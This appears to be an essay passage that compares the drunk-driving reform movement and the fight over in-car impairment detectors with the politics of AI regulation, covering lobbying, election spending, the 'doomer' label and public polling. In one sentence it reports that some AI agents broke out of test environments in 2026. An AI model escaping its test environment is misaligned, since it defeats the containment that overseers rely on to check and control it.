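By the late 1990s, few people would defend driving while very drunk, so the alcohol and restaurant trades defended moderate drinkers instead. John Doyle of the American Beverage Institute, a trade group, argued in 2000 that the rules were turning responsible social drinkers into outcasts, according to Lerner. Doyle said his job was to "defend drinking and driving". Libertarians called further restrictions "neoprohibitionist", meaning that the reformers were really trying to stop people from drinking.

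MADD's founder, Candy Lightner, gave the charge some support. She left the organization in 1985 and lobbied for the American Beverage Institute in the 1990s. In 2002 she said that MADD had become far more neoprohibitionist than she had ever wanted, and that she had set out to fight drunk driving, not alcohol itself.

The trade's best argument is that most of the danger comes from very drunk drivers. In a 2005 study of crashes in two American cities, Richard Blomberg and colleagues estimated that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% was about 1.4 times as likely to crash as a sober one. The risk was about 2.7 times as high at 0.08% and more than 20 times as high at 0.15%. Police who spend their time on people who had two glasses of wine may miss much drunker drivers.

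But a lower limit may also influence heavy drinkers, who have to decide before the first drink whether to bring the car. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018. NHTSA reported that fatal crashes per mile fell by about 20% in Utah between 2016 and 2019, compared with about 6% in the rest of the country. This isn't conclusive, because it covers only one state and the lower limit was in force for only the last of the three years. Most states have kept 0.08, which is high by international standards. Lerner notes that countries closer to eliminating drunk driving use a limit of 0.02.

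A newer dispute concerns the car itself. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical article in a conservative outlet, reports that the agency had issued no such rule as of October 2026. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In July Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the mandate, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*).

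The name "kill switch" suggests that an official could turn off someone's car remotely. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, wrote that the government will not do this, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) also tried to correct the claims on social media.

The opponents have a better argument about errors. NHTSA itself warned that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions of mistakes a year. A detector that wrongly stops one sober trip in a thousand will stop a million in every billion, and some of those drivers will be going to a hospital or leaving a dangerous place. Supporters can reply that about 12,000 people a year die in crashes with an impaired driver, and that a car could give a warning or limit its speed before refusing to move. MADD has won the first of Bloomfield's two arguments, over whether drunk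 driving is wrong, and its opponents now object almost entirely to the remedy.

### The backlash over AI

Opponents of AI regulation still dispute both arguments. In October 2025, after an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fear of AI, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, in this case allegedly by supporting rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

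This suspicion has an economic basis. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year. That would be negligible for Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on compliance. But lawmakers can write rules that avoid this effect. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it costs Anthropic more than it costs a start-up. A rule can also be good for the public even if the company supporting it expects to profit from it.

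The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The fund argues that a single national standard would be better than 50 different state laws, which is reasonable, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state. But until Congress passes such a standard, defeating state laws leaves developers with fewer rules.

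Both sides are spending on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A legislator who sees tens of millions of dollars go into a colleague's race may still avoid the subject, even if the argument about AI's dangers remains unsettled.

Calling someone a "doomer" turns a claim about risk into a personality type. People who use the word have a fair complaint about failed alarms. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 because of fears of misuse, then released it in full that November without any disaster. A critic who predicts catastrophe from each new model, and moves the date when nothing happens, is hard to trust. But some warnings have come true. Safety researchers had said for years that AI agents might break out of test environments, and in 2026 some agents did. The label also lumps together Amodei, who builds frontier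 models, and Nate Soares, who thinks nobody should. When people treat a warning as a sign of the speaker's camp, they have less reason to check whether it is right.

Some of the industry's critics instead charge that talk of extinction is advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, among others, have argued that it makes the products sound more powerful than they are and distracts from harms that companies are causing now. Anthropic's prospectus, as excerpted by Ban RSI, offers them some support because it presents the same activity as both a selling point and a danger. On one page, Anthropic tells investors that each Claude model helps to build the next and calls this a major structural advantage. On another, it warns that risks to humanity will increase as AI takes over AI research.

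The charge that the warnings are marketing explains less than it seems to. Companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, so they would probably include the warning whether or not it helped sales. Many of the people who give such warnings have nothing to sell, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to stay free to criticize OpenAI. If the warnings were only marketing, the industry would probably also welcome Ban RSI, and the industry's political fund would probably support legislators like Bores.

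### Public worry and public blame

In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

Polling suggests that people can worry about a technology without becoming angry at those who make or use it. The share of people who told Gallup they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while about half of Americans in Pew's surveys remained more concerned than excited about AI throughout that period. Trust may have risen partly because some people grew more comfortable with AI, since the share who told Gallup that it does more harm than good fell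 from 40% to 31% over the same two years. The trust question also covered all businesses, and most companies that use AI never train a frontier model.

Americans knew that drunk driving killed people long before they blamed the drivers. The usual polls about AI ask about the technology and about regulation, so they don't measure whether the public has begun to blame developers. A pollster who wanted to measure that would have to ask people whether it is wrong to train a model that its developers think might cause a catastrophe, and whether they would think less of a friend who took a job doing it.
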